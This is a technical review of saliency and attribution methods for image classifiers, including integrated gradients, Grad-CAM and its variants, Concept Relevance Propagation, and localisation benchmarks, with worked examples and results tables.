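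The evidence for the "convertible" variant is somewhat stronger. Another figure in the paper shows several sports cars, each with the region for the most influential feature map on the same question, and in most of them the region includes the top of the car. This result is at least plausible, since the roof distinguishes the two kinds of car. Leino and colleagues describe these pictures as the receptive fields of a feature map, but the receptive fields of a whole feature map cover the entire image, so the pictures presumably show the patch around a single strongly responding position.

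Asking about a difference between classes does not require internal units, however. Their comparison of methods credits only influence-directed explanations with a free choice of the quantity to explain, but the definition of integrated gradients accepts any differentiable output. Because the method is linear, a map for the difference is simply one map minus the other:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(F_{\text{sports car}} - F_{\text{convertible}}) = \mathrm{IG}_i(F_{\text{sports car}}) - \mathrm{IG}_i(F_{\text{convertible}})$$

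In an integrated-gradients map of the same difference between the classes, a wheel that supported both equally would also cancel out, and a roof that favoured "sports car" would remain. A fair comparison would therefore set the roof picture against that map, which Leino and colleagues did not produce.

### The test that used integrated gradients

Elsewhere in the paper, Leino and colleagues compared their measure with integrated gradients, which they had found outperformed similar methods. They used VGG16 and images from five randomly chosen ImageNet classes. In one condition, they ranked the input features by integrated gradients and switched them off, starting with the highest-ranked. In the other, they ranked the units of the first fully connected layer by internal influence and set their activations to zero, also starting with the highest-ranked. After each step, they recorded the output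 for the predicted class, scaled so that 1 was the average output for intact images and 0 was the output for an empty image.

The 2018 comparison used two rankings in each condition. One ranked features separately for each image, and the other ranked them by their average influence over the whole class. Removing internal units lowered the output more steeply than removing pixels did. The class-wide ranking did almost as well as the per-image rankings for internal units, but clearly worse for pixels.

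These curves support the claim that a few units matter consistently to a class. They provide very little evidence about location, because a fully connected unit has no position in the image, and switching one off, as Leino and colleagues did, doesn't remove an identifiable region.

The two horizontal axes aren't comparable either. One percent of the input is about 1,500 pixel values, and one percent of the layer is 41 units. Those units combine evidence from the entire photograph and are only two layers from the logits, so removing them should do more damage than blanking scattered pixels, even if the pixel ranking is perfect.

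Class-wide pixel rankings did poorly because cars appear at different places in different photographs, so an average over many images barely helps locate the wheel in any one of them. Leino and colleagues called the result unsurprising.

In an earlier version of the paper, Leino and colleagues ran the same kind of test on handwritten 3s with LeNet, a small convolutional network, and the result was less one-sided. Removing the top pixels lowered the output faster at first, but internal units did better overall, with an area under the curve about 8 percent smaller. They suggested that a few pixels are often enough to change a digit's label. Which ranking looks better thus depends on the images and on how many features the experimenter removes.

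That version also tied internal units to a known image feature without drawing a picture. Leino and colleagues trained a network to grade diabetic eye disease. The mildest grade shows only microaneurysms, which are swellings too small to display well in an attribution map. The network recognised about 15 percent of the mildest cases, and a selection of influential units did better. They blurred all the images slightly, which removed the microaneurysms, and trained a second network.

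The second network never predicted the mildest grade, and the researchers found no set of units that recognised it. This is good evidence that the original network needed fine detail to detect early disease, but weaker evidence about the units, because a network that never learned to recognise a grade is unlikely to contain units specialised for it.

### Concept Relevance Propagation

The most developed way of splitting a map by channel adds a mask to layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes scores backwards from layer to layer. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) describe it in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*.

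In the unmasked version, each unit $j$ has a relevance score $R_j$ and divides it among the units that feed it, in proportion to their inputs. If $a_i$ is the activation of a lower unit and $w_{ij}$ the weight on its connection to $j$, the lower unit receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

For example, a unit with a relevance of 6 and inputs of 2 and 1 passes 4 to the first input and 2 to the second. The process starts at the class score and ends at the pixels, and the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

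Concept Relevance Propagation multiplies each $R_j$ in a chosen layer by a mask $m_j$, which is 1 for units in the selected channel and 0 for all others:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,m_j R_j$$

Only relevance that passes through the selected channel reaches the pixels. The values in the resulting map add up to the channel's total contribution to the prediction, and the maps of all the channels in the layer add up to the unmasked map. Conductance is related to integrated gradients in the same way, but the rules for dividing the credit are different. To indicate what a channel stands for, the method adds example images in which that channel contributed most to a prediction, cropped to the relevant parts.

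Achtibat and colleagues applied this to a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The unmasked map mainly marked the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. Their maps for other birds also almost always marked the head or upper body, so the map showed little about what set this species apart.

The channel maps were more informative. One channel responded to red spots and another to black eyes, both on the head. Two responded to dots on the bird's body, and another to elongated dots and stripes on the wings. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature for the prediction, although the unmasked map had drawn attention to the head. One likely reason is that relevance from several channels adds up on the small area of the head, while relevance from the dots is spread over the whole body. The "red spot" channel also showed that the network was using a strip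 of red in the tail feathers.

Masks can separate channels that react to the same place but have opposite effects. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels in a version of VGG16 that all became active on buttons and keys, so pictures of where they were active would have looked much alike. For a photograph of a remote control, the two channels that responded most to round buttons supported the correct label, a channel for keyboard keys counted against it, and the fourth had no effect. For a laptop, the pattern was almost reversed.

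A channel can also have several uses. In a photograph of a safe, the network relied partly on a watermark across the middle. One of the channels involved also responded to watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops and can openers. This led Achtibat and colleagues to discover that images of many classes carried similar marks. In other photographs, the same channel helped the network recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads. When they switched off the twenty channels most relevant to the safe's watermark, they found that the watermark contributed to the prediction but did not determine it.

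#### Do people understand the maps better?

Achtibat and colleagues tested this with two VGG16 networks, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image as a clue. Participants saw explanations for images with the border and decided whether the border had influenced the prediction. The researchers recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned 25 people to each of five explanation methods. The table gives results for three of these methods.

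| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Relevance Propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so people learned almost nothing from the integrated-gradients maps. Yet they were the most confident group, at about 77 percent, compared with 76 percent for the Concept Relevance Propagation group. Perceived clarity was a poor guide to whether an explanation worked, since people rated integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation as the clearest methods and Concept Relevance Propagation as the least clear.

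The study doesn't isolate the effect of location. The Concept Relevance Propagation group saw example images as well as maps, and an example with a dark border could have revealed the answer. Integrated gradients may also have been at a disadvantage, because it could not have marked a black border if its baseline was black.

A better comparison is with plain layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides credit by the same rules but without masks or examples. Participants did significantly worse with it than with Concept Relevance Propagation. Splitting the map and adding examples therefore helped people, but we can't tell from this study how much each contributed. Achtibat and colleagues caution that the result may also depend on the participants' training and on the fact that they were told about the border in advance.

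### Maps of concepts

Later methods often replace channels with concepts, which are combinations of channels that stand for something recognisable, such as stripes. A cheap way to locate a concept is to add up the layer's channels, each weighted by how strongly it goes with the concept. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, derive the weights from example images supplied by the user. For each channel, they subtract the average activation on random images from the average on examples of the concept. If $p_k$ is the weight of channel $k$ and $F_k$ its grid of activations, the map is

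$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k p_k F_k\Big)$$

*ConEx* (2026) uses nearly the same formula but does not learn concepts from full example images, because their backgrounds can contaminate the result. Like Grad-CAM, *CE-FAM* (2025) takes its weights from gradients, in this case those of a predicted concept score.

All three map where the network's internal grid responds to the concept, but they don't trace the response back to the pixels that caused it, which can be elsewhere in the image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found examples of this in a vision transformer, a network that mixes information from the whole image at every layer. One learned feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor. Attribution showed that spilled pills elsewhere in the picture were driving it, and the feature became active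 only when there was also a frowning face.

Han and colleagues also tested the step from feature to image directly. They started with a blank image, inserted patches of the photograph in order of their attribution scores, and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. It recovered much faster than when they first inserted the patches where the feature was most active. Of the attribution methods they tried, including integrated gradients, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers did best. The test shows which patches drive a feature, but not whether the feature matters to a prediction.

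The displacement was rare in early layers and affected about 14 percent of the features inspected in layer 22. In a convolutional network, the size of a unit's receptive field limits the displacement. In conv4_1, whatever activates a unit must lie within about 30 pixels of the centre of its patch. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, the receptive field is 196 pixels wide, so an activation map could be much further off.

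Locating a concept also doesn't show how much it contributed to the output. De Santis and colleagues measure this by applying integrated gradients to a layer's activations instead of the pixels, keeping the positive scores, and counting those that match the concept in both channel and position. When a network labelled a photograph of an ox "dalmatian", the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the logit.

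The researchers checked the concept scores on small networks trained to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. Each class had its own tag, a letter in a coloured square, which appeared on anywhere from none to all of the training images. They then put the wrong tags on test images. Accuracy would collapse if a network relied on the tags and hold up if it relied on the objects. The concept scores for cucumbers and for the taxi tag closely followed these results.

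The zebra tag was an exception. When every training image had a tag, the network classified any image without a cucumber or taxi tag as "zebra", whether or not the zebra tag was there. The concept score for the zebra tag was correctly close to zero. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM highlighted the entire image rather than the tag. The network relied on the absence of the other two tags, which has no location in an image, so it is hard to see what a correct map could have marked.

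Concept scores do not add up to the prediction, partly because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap and a user may not think of the concept that mattered most. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show whether a list of concepts is complete.

### What the top few units leave out

An analyst can use conductance to calculate what share of the output passes through the displayed units, but internal influence gives no such share. The two conv4_1 pictures of the sports car therefore gave no indication of whether the units they showed accounted for most of the prediction or only a small part of it.

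Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, calculate how many units are enough to guarantee a prediction. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats, dogs and birds. Its last convolutional layer has 512 channels, and the final step takes the average activation of each, a number between 0 and 1, and combines them linearly into three logits. A set of channels is sufficient if fixing their values keeps the predicted class ahead of every rival, whatever values the other channels take. If $\Delta_q$ is the amount by which channel $q$ favours the predicted class over rival $k$, $z_q$ its actual value and $\delta$ a constant, the worst-case lead of a set $S$ is

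$$\Gamma_k(S) = \delta + \sum_{q \in S} z_q\,\Delta_q + \sum_{q \notin S} \min(0, \Delta_q)$$

The set is sufficient if this lead is positive for every rival. Hoarau and colleagues remove channels one at a time until no further removal is possible, then apply integrated gradients to those that remain. The finished map is a weighted sum of the channels' own maps:

$$\mathrm{IG}^{S}_i(x) = \sum_{q \in S} w_q\,\mathrm{IG}^{z_q}_i(x)$$

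where $w_q$ is the weight of channel $q$ in the logit of the predicted class.

On average, a sufficient set contained 354 of the 512 channels with the most thorough search and 372 with a faster one, so a picture of the top two channels would fall far short. The standard is strict because it allows the remaining channels to take combinations of values that no photograph would produce. The size of a sufficient set also differs from the number of channels a network can't do without. In GoogLeNet, removing about four channels was enough on average to change the label, but a few channels can have that effect without being enough to guarantee the label on their own.

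Even a minimal sufficient set isn't unique. Suppose a network's preference for "cat" over "dog" is $3z_1 + 2z_2 - z_3$, and the channels have the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Fixing only the first channel leaves "cat" with a worst-case lead of $2.7 - 1 = 1.7$, and fixing only the second leaves $1.6 - 1 = 0.6$, so either channel is sufficient alone. If one responds to ears and the other to whiskers, two equally valid explanations would highlight different parts of the cat. Hoarau and colleagues note that the set their method finds depends on the order of removal, and that several units often encode the same concept. They judged the heat maps only by eye.

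Showing more units leaves less out, but the additional pictures may be harder to interpret. *LLEXICORP* (2025) presents a system that explains a convolutional network's predictions to ordinary users as a list of concepts. In its user study, participants agreed that the highlighted areas contained the concept in 61 percent of cases, and agreement dropped considerably for lower-ranked concepts. When participants accepted both the concept and its highlighted area, they found the explanation useful 89 percent of the time.

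## Heat maps built from a whole convolutional layer

Adding up all the channels of a layer produces a single heat map, called a class activation map, so there is no need to choose which units to show. Most of the evidence since 2018 about explanations from inside a network concerns these maps. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that create, refine or analyse them.

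A layer map shows the total response of the channels that favour a class at each position of the layer's grid, with the grid enlarged to cover the photograph. Unlike a picture of one unit, it usually doesn't trace the response back to the pixels that drive it, and viewers can't tell which channels produced the total. A layer map that highlights the right place is therefore only indirect evidence that single-unit pictures, like those of the sports car, do too.

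### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each channel one weight, the average gradient of the class's logit over all positions in the channel. If $y$ is the logit, $A^k_{ij}$ the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ the number of positions, the weight and the map are

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

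For a single photograph, $\alpha_k$ is the average internal influence of the channel's units. Because $\alpha_k$ is multiplied by the channel's activations, an influential channel adds nothing to the map where it is inactive.

An invented layer with two channels on a 2 by 2 grid shows the whole procedure. Its activations and gradients are

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 4\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^1} = \begin{pmatrix}6 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 3 & 2\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^2} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ -1 & -3\end{pmatrix}$$

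1. Average each channel's gradients. The weights are $8/4 = 2$ and $-4/4 = -1$.
2. Multiply each channel by its weight and add the results:

$$2A^1 - A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 8\\ -3 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

3. Replace negative values with zero, which leaves 3 and 8 in the top row and zeros below.
4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest grid values. For an image of 4 by 4 pixels, the result is

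$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 4.25 & 6.75 & 8\\ 2.25 & 3.19 & 5.06 & 6\\ 0.75 & 1.06 & 1.69 & 2\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Selvaraju and colleagues added the third step because negative values probably belong to other classes in the image. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class.

### How coarse the map is

The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has a 14 by 14 grid of positions, so each position stands for a square 16 pixels wide. Enlarging the grid smooths the map but adds no detail. It can also spread colour into places where the grid had none, as in the third row of the example.

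Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues worked out what this means for small targets. The hottest point of an enlarged map lies at the centre of a grid cell. A target narrower than a cell may not contain any cell's centre, in which case no choice of channel weights can put the hottest point on it. To ensure that some choice of weights can do so wherever the target lies, the target has to span about two cells in each direction, or four cells in total. In VGG16 that is a square 32 pixels wide, about 2 percent of the image. A ResNet usually ends with a 7 by 7 grid, where four cells cover about 8 percent.

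The cell also shows only roughly where the evidence came from, because a unit in VGG16's last convolutional layer has a receptive field far wider than its cell.

### What averaging the gradient hides

In the worked example, Grad-CAM's highest value, 8, was at the top right position, where both gradients are zero, so small changes there would not affect the logit. The value was high because channel 1 was very active there and the channel's weight came from gradients at other positions.

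Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, removed the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

$$H_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

If a single fully connected layer computes the logit from the grid, the gradients are that layer's weights. Each value $H_{ij}$ is then exactly the amount that its position adds to the logit, and the logit is the sum of these values plus the layer's bias. In the example, the values are 12, 0, −3 and −4, so the logit is 5 if the bias is zero.

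LayerCAM also keeps the gradients separate, but discards the negative ones before multiplying:

$$M_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The table compares the finished maps with what each position added to the logit.

| Position | Added to the logit | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 12 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
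| Top right | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | −4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

LayerCAM marks the bottom right position because channel 1 added 2 there, even though channel 2 subtracted 6. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed LayerCAM to locate objects precisely enough to help train other vision systems. Marking a position with mixed evidence may do little harm for that purpose, but it hides the evidence against the class when the map is used to explain a prediction.

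Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM highlights only positions that raised the score, for any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer. These are positions in the last convolutional layer's output, and the proof does not show which pixels activated them. The proof also doesn't cover VGG16, which has three fully connected layers, so the product of gradient and activation can differ from what a position contributed to the score.

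The flaw in Grad-CAM also disappears in many common networks. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet average each channel over all positions before the final layer, so every position in a channel has the same gradient and averaging the gradients changes nothing. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore give identical maps at the last convolutional layer. To compare the two methods, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that don't average channels over positions.

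On those modified networks, Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 object classes. Yet they overlapped slightly better with outlines of the objects, at 31.8 percent compared with 29.1 percent on the ResNet. People also judged Grad-CAM's highlights more focused on the object for most classes. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM spreads its highlights beyond the parts the network used, which happens to cover more of the object. In chest scans, this spreading made it look as though a network had recognised lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs.

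Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found a similar conflict with a method that lies between the two. They arranged the gradients in a table, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and kept only the table's strongest patterns. Their single-layer maps put 2.19 times as much weight on brain tumours as an evenly spread map would, compared with 2.02 for HiResCAM and 1.65 for Grad-CAM. But HiResCAM predicts the effect of small changes in the activations more accurately, because it uses the full gradient. They acknowledge that their method gives up some of that accuracy for a more concentrated map.

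### Earlier layers and combined maps

Earlier layers have a finer grid, but Grad-CAM rarely works well there. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between spatial detail and high-level patterns, and found that maps from shallower layers were much worse at separating classes.

*NormGrad* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2019) applied Grad-CAM at the end of each of VGG16's five blocks of layers, using a photograph of a cat and a dog. Only the last two blocks gave useful maps for "tiger cat". *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) ran a larger test with ResNet-50, checking whether the hottest point of each map fell on the right object. At most layers, Grad-CAM did worse than always choosing the centre of the image, which was right 69.6 percent of the time.

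They attribute the problem to Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients. Channels in early layers often respond to both cats and dogs, so their activations alone can't separate the two animals. The gradients can differ between the cat's position and the dog's, but Grad-CAM replaces them with their average over the whole channel.

Early layers may still contain information about the class. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) takes its channel weights from layer-wise relevance propagation instead of gradients, and reports class-specific maps even from shallow layers. Grad-CAM's failure at those layers is therefore weak evidence against other explanations that use them. The sports car pictures came from conv4_1, at the start of VGG16's fourth block, so results for Grad-CAM at the last layer have little bearing on them.

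#### NormGrad

NormGrad can produce a map at any depth. It is based on how the network would learn from the photograph. During training, the adjustment to a filter is a sum of contributions from every position where the filter applies. For a filter that covers one position at a time, the size of the contribution from position $u$ is

$$m_u = \lVert g_u \rVert\,\lVert x_u \rVert$$

where $x_u$ lists the activations of all channels at that position, $g_u$ lists their gradients, and the bars stand for the length of a list treated as a vector. Because lengths are never negative, evidence against a class counts as much as evidence for it. In the worked example, the bottom right position scores about 8, although it lowers the logit by 4. In the photograph of the cat and the dog, the map for "tiger cat" marked both animals.

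A selective version multiplies each activation by its gradient, keeps only the positive products, and takes the norm of the resulting vector. Rebuffi and colleagues also tested gradient times activation, which is the HiResCAM formula under an older name.

They then combined maps from different depths by adding or multiplying them, so that deep layers could indicate the class and shallow layers could add detail. They tried four ways of weighting the layers, such as giving more weight to layers whose activations made the class easier to identify. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the hottest point fell within 15 pixels of the right object. Each cell gives the result for the best single layer, followed by the result for the best combination. In the difficult images, the object covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other kind of object is present.

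| Method | ResNet-50, all images | ResNet-50, difficult | VGG16, all images | VGG16, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 90.3 → 90.5 | 82.3 → 82.6 | 86.6 → 80.6 | 74.0 → 67.8 |
| Gradient times activation | 90.2 → 91.2 | 81.9 → 83.8 | 86.4 → 86.9 | 74.5 → 77.4 |
| NormGrad | 84.6 → 83.5 | 72.2 → 70.2 | 81.9 → 81.8 | 64.8 → 64.6 |
| Selective NormGrad | 87.4 → 88.7 | 77.0 → 79.1 | 86.0 → 86.8 | 72.6 → 74.5 |

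Combining layers improved the two methods that keep both the position and the sign of the evidence by 0.5 to 2.9 points. Plain NormGrad became slightly worse. Grad-CAM lost about 6 points on VGG16, probably because its maps from early layers contain little information about the class. Gradient times activation beat both versions of NormGrad throughout.

Combining layers helps most with small objects, as expected from the size of the grid cells. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues added a layer with a finer grid, the map's hottest point landed on the smallest objects 21 percentage points more often, but on the largest only 1 point more often. *Poly-CAM* (2022) also combines several layers, but without gradients, to keep their noise out of the map.

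### Integrated gradients at a hidden layer

Keeping gradients position by position does not fix saturation, so both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM may miss evidence when the logit has levelled off. Applying integrated gradients to a layer's activations instead of the pixels avoids this. If $A'$ is the set of activations for a baseline image, the map is

$$L_{ij} = \sum_k \big(A^k_{ij} - A'^k_{ij}\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y\big(A' + \beta(A - A')\big)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,d\beta$$

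The map satisfies completeness. When a single fully connected layer follows the grid and the baseline activations are all zero, the gradient is constant along the path, so the map is identical to HiResCAM's. Integrated gradients and maps from inside the network therefore overlap.

Integrating gradients over a hidden layer's activations requires a new choice of baseline. In *RSI-Grad-CAM*, Lucas, Lerma and colleagues (2022) point out that a black image is an intuitive way to represent an empty input, but that it is unclear which hidden-layer activations would mean a feature is absent.

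Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Grad-CAM*, put the path back in the image. They make copies of the photograph at increasing brightness, starting from black, and compute a map much like Grad-CAM's for each one. The finished map is the average:

$$M = \int_0^1 \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\Big[\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y(\alpha)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big]\big(A^k(\alpha) - A^k(0)\big)\Big)\,d\alpha$$

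Here $\alpha$ is the brightness of the copy, and $A^k(0)$ is the channel's grid of activations for the black image. The gains over ordinary Grad-CAM were small. With VGG16, the share of the map inside boxes around objects rose from 55.4 to 55.9 percent. With only the top 15 percent of pixels as input, the network's confidence fell by 48.0 percent, compared with 49.5 percent for Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, a map with 20 steps took 54.8 milliseconds, compared with 11.3 for Grad-CAM.

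Lucas and colleagues integrate only the channel weights. Their Riemann–Stieltjes sum is the same as the short step-by-step formula for conductance, so each channel's weight is its conductance divided by the number of positions. The map then multiplies this weight by the channel's activations, as Grad-CAM does, so the activations count twice. If the gradients are constant and the baseline activations are zero, doubling a channel's activations quadruples its contribution to the map, while in Grad-CAM it would only double it.

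Both hybrids reduce the effect of saturation, but they still use one weight per channel, either at each step or for the whole path. They can therefore assign importance to a position because of gradients at other positions, as Grad-CAM did in the worked example.

### How channels cancel when added

The sum over channels can look very different from any single channel. Shu (2026) studied this in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* by sending the activations of each channel in a network's last stage backwards through the network to produce a full-size image. The raw signal was too noisy to show clear structure, so Shu rescaled it at several points.

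The pictures of individual channels still contained most of the scene, although they differed in texture, colour and emphasis. Shu then weighted each picture by how much its channel counted for or against the predicted class. The sum of the positively weighted pictures showed both the object and the background, as did the sum of the negatively weighted ones. When Shu added the two sums, most of what remained was on the object. This happened in four convolutional networks and on two photo collections, one of birds and one of pets.

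Shu explains the result by splitting each channel's picture $V_k$ into a scene $B$ that all channels share and a remainder $\delta_k$ specific to the channel. If $c_k$ is the amount of the shared scene in channel $k$ and $w_k$ the channel's weight for the class, the sum is

$$\sum_k w_k V_k = B\sum_k w_k c_k + \sum_k w_k\,\delta_k$$

The shared scene disappears if the positive and negative terms in $\sum_k w_k c_k$ cancel. Suppose one channel's picture has strength 5 on a car's wheel and 3 on the road, and another's has 2 on the wheel and 3 on the road. With weights of +1 and −1, the sum is 3 on the wheel and 0 on the road.

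Part of the pattern may come from the method. Shu trained the rescaling steps to reproduce the original photograph, which favours pictures that contain the whole scene. When Shu added a mild penalty for spreading over the image, the pictures became more concentrated and reproduced the photograph about as well. The training objective therefore partly determines how much background a channel's picture contains. The pattern may also be specific to convolutional networks, since the full sum gave no such gain in a vision transformer.

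Channel pictures contained some information about what the network used. Shu took one photograph of a Birman cat and ranked the channels by how much of each channel's picture fell on the tail. Shu then removed 70 percent of the channels and had the network classify other Birmans. The average probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when the channels ranked highest for the tail were removed first, 0.88 when they were removed last, and 0.83 when the order was random. This evidence comes from one class and one reference photograph.

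If Shu's account is right, a picture of one deep channel can show background that has almost no effect on the logit once the other channels are included, while a heat map of the whole layer would leave that background dark.

### Where the family stands now

Researchers have since changed almost every part of the Grad-CAM formula. Eshghi and colleagues describe methods that avoid gradients altogether. Score-CAM masks the image with each channel's activations and uses the resulting class score as the channel's weight. Ablation-CAM removes channels and records how far the class score falls. Both measure a channel's effect more directly than a gradient does, but they can need a separate run of the network for every channel. On Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' computer, Score-CAM was about eight times slower than the gradient methods.

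Finer-CAM explains why a network preferred one class to a similar one, rather than changing how the weights are computed. Leino and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with "sports car" and "convertible", but Finer-CAM adds up the whole layer. Eshghi and colleagues report that this improved localisation of birds for Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Score-CAM. It works best when the two classes look similar.

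Eshghi and colleagues see the field moving from explaining one class score with one coarse layer towards comparing classes, using several layers at once, and explaining vision transformers. They conclude that no channel-weighting method yet guarantees faithfulness and fine detail with little computation for every kind of network. They also decline to rank all the methods together, because papers use different rules to measure overlap with object outlines, changes in confidence and the position of the hottest point.

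## Tests against marked objects and known relevant regions

Researchers often compare explanation methods by scoring their maps against a mask, the set of pixels that someone has marked as relevant. In photographs and medical scans, the mask usually outlines an object or a diseased area. In artificial scenes, researchers can control which object the network has to use. Grad-CAM scores higher than integrated gradients on photographs of pets, but far lower on artificial scenes.

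### Three scores and their chance levels

The pointing game uses only each map's highest-scoring pixel, which counts as a hit if it lies inside the mask. A method's result is the percentage of images with a hit.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, proposed two measures that use more of the map. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the mask. Relevance rank accuracy takes as many top-scoring pixels as the mask contains and reports what share of them lie inside it. If $R_p$ is the score of pixel $p$, $G$ the mask, $K$ the number of pixels in the mask and $P_K$ the set of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels, the two measures are

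$$\text{mass} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_p R_p}, \qquad \text{rank} = \frac{|P_K \cap G|}{K}$$

Mass accuracy requires scores that are never negative, so a signed map has to be converted first.

Take an invented image of 4 by 4 pixels whose mask is the 2 by 2 square at the top left. One map of it is scattered and the other is blurred:

$$\text{scattered} = \begin{pmatrix}6 & 5 & 0 & 0\\ 4 & 0 & 0 & 9\\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{blurred} = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 4 & 2 & 1\\ 4 & 3 & 2 & 1\\ 2 & 2 & 2 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

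| Measure | Scattered map | Blurred map | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | miss | hit | 25% |
| Mass accuracy | 15/25 = 60% | 16/33 = 48% | 25% |
| Rank accuracy | 3/4 = 75% | 4/4 = 100% | 25% |

The blurred map wins on two measures and loses on the third, so the choice of measure can decide which method comes out ahead.

For all three measures, the chance level is the share of the image that the mask covers. A randomly placed point lands inside the mask that often, an evenly spread map puts that share of its attribution there, and a random ordering of the pixels gives that rank accuracy on average. In the pointing game, however, chance is too easy a standard for photographs, because objects tend to be near the middle and always choosing the centre does well.

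Mass accuracy is too generous to a picture of a single unit, as in the earlier example of the wheel's quarter, but rank accuracy is much less so. Suppose a 60 by 60 pixel picture from conv4_1 fell entirely on a pet whose outline contains 14,885 pixels. Three quarters of the 14,885 top-ranked pixels would have to be chosen at random from those outside the picture's patch, which all tie at zero, so its rank accuracy would be only about 43 percent.

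### Pets, lungs and brain tumours

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) used three image collections: photographs of pets, chest X-rays on which clinicians marked areas infected by COVID-19, and chest X-rays with marked cases of pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall.

Cedro and Chlebus trained 11 models on each collection to tell two classes apart. Seven were ResNets and DenseNets trained from scratch. A ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet, and a DenseNet-121 on other chest X-rays. The other two were vision transformers. They trained every model with three random seeds and explained 200 test images per seed.

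They compared five explanation methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, GradientSHAP and feature permutation. GradientSHAP is related to integrated gradients but samples baselines and adds noise. Feature permutation swaps 16-by-16-pixel patches between images and measures how the model's performance changes. The table gives rank accuracy for the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Collection | Average mask (chance) | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients | Feature permutation |
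|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.458 | 0.358 | 0.367 | 0.372 |
| COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.266 | 0.201 | 0.247 | 0.292 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

These scores are modest compared with chance. Grad-CAM did about one and a half times as well as a random ordering on the pet images and the COVID-19 scans, and integrated gradients did only 10 to 20 percent better. On the COVID-19 scans, plain gradients beat integrated gradients in all 11 models, so averaging gradients along a path did not help on this measure.

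Grad-CAM scored higher than integrated gradients on pets in all nine convolutional networks, and on COVID-19 in eight of them. Its lead on pets was largest on this ResNet-50, at 0.100. On DenseNet-201 the lead was 0.012, smaller than the variation between random seeds.

Pretraining ResNet-50 on ImageNet raised Grad-CAM's score on pets from 0.373 to 0.458, but raised the score of integrated gradients only from 0.339 to 0.358. The network classified the pets almost perfectly with and without pretraining, but the two versions may have relied on different features. If so, part of the increase in Grad-CAM's score reflects a change in the network rather than a better explanation.

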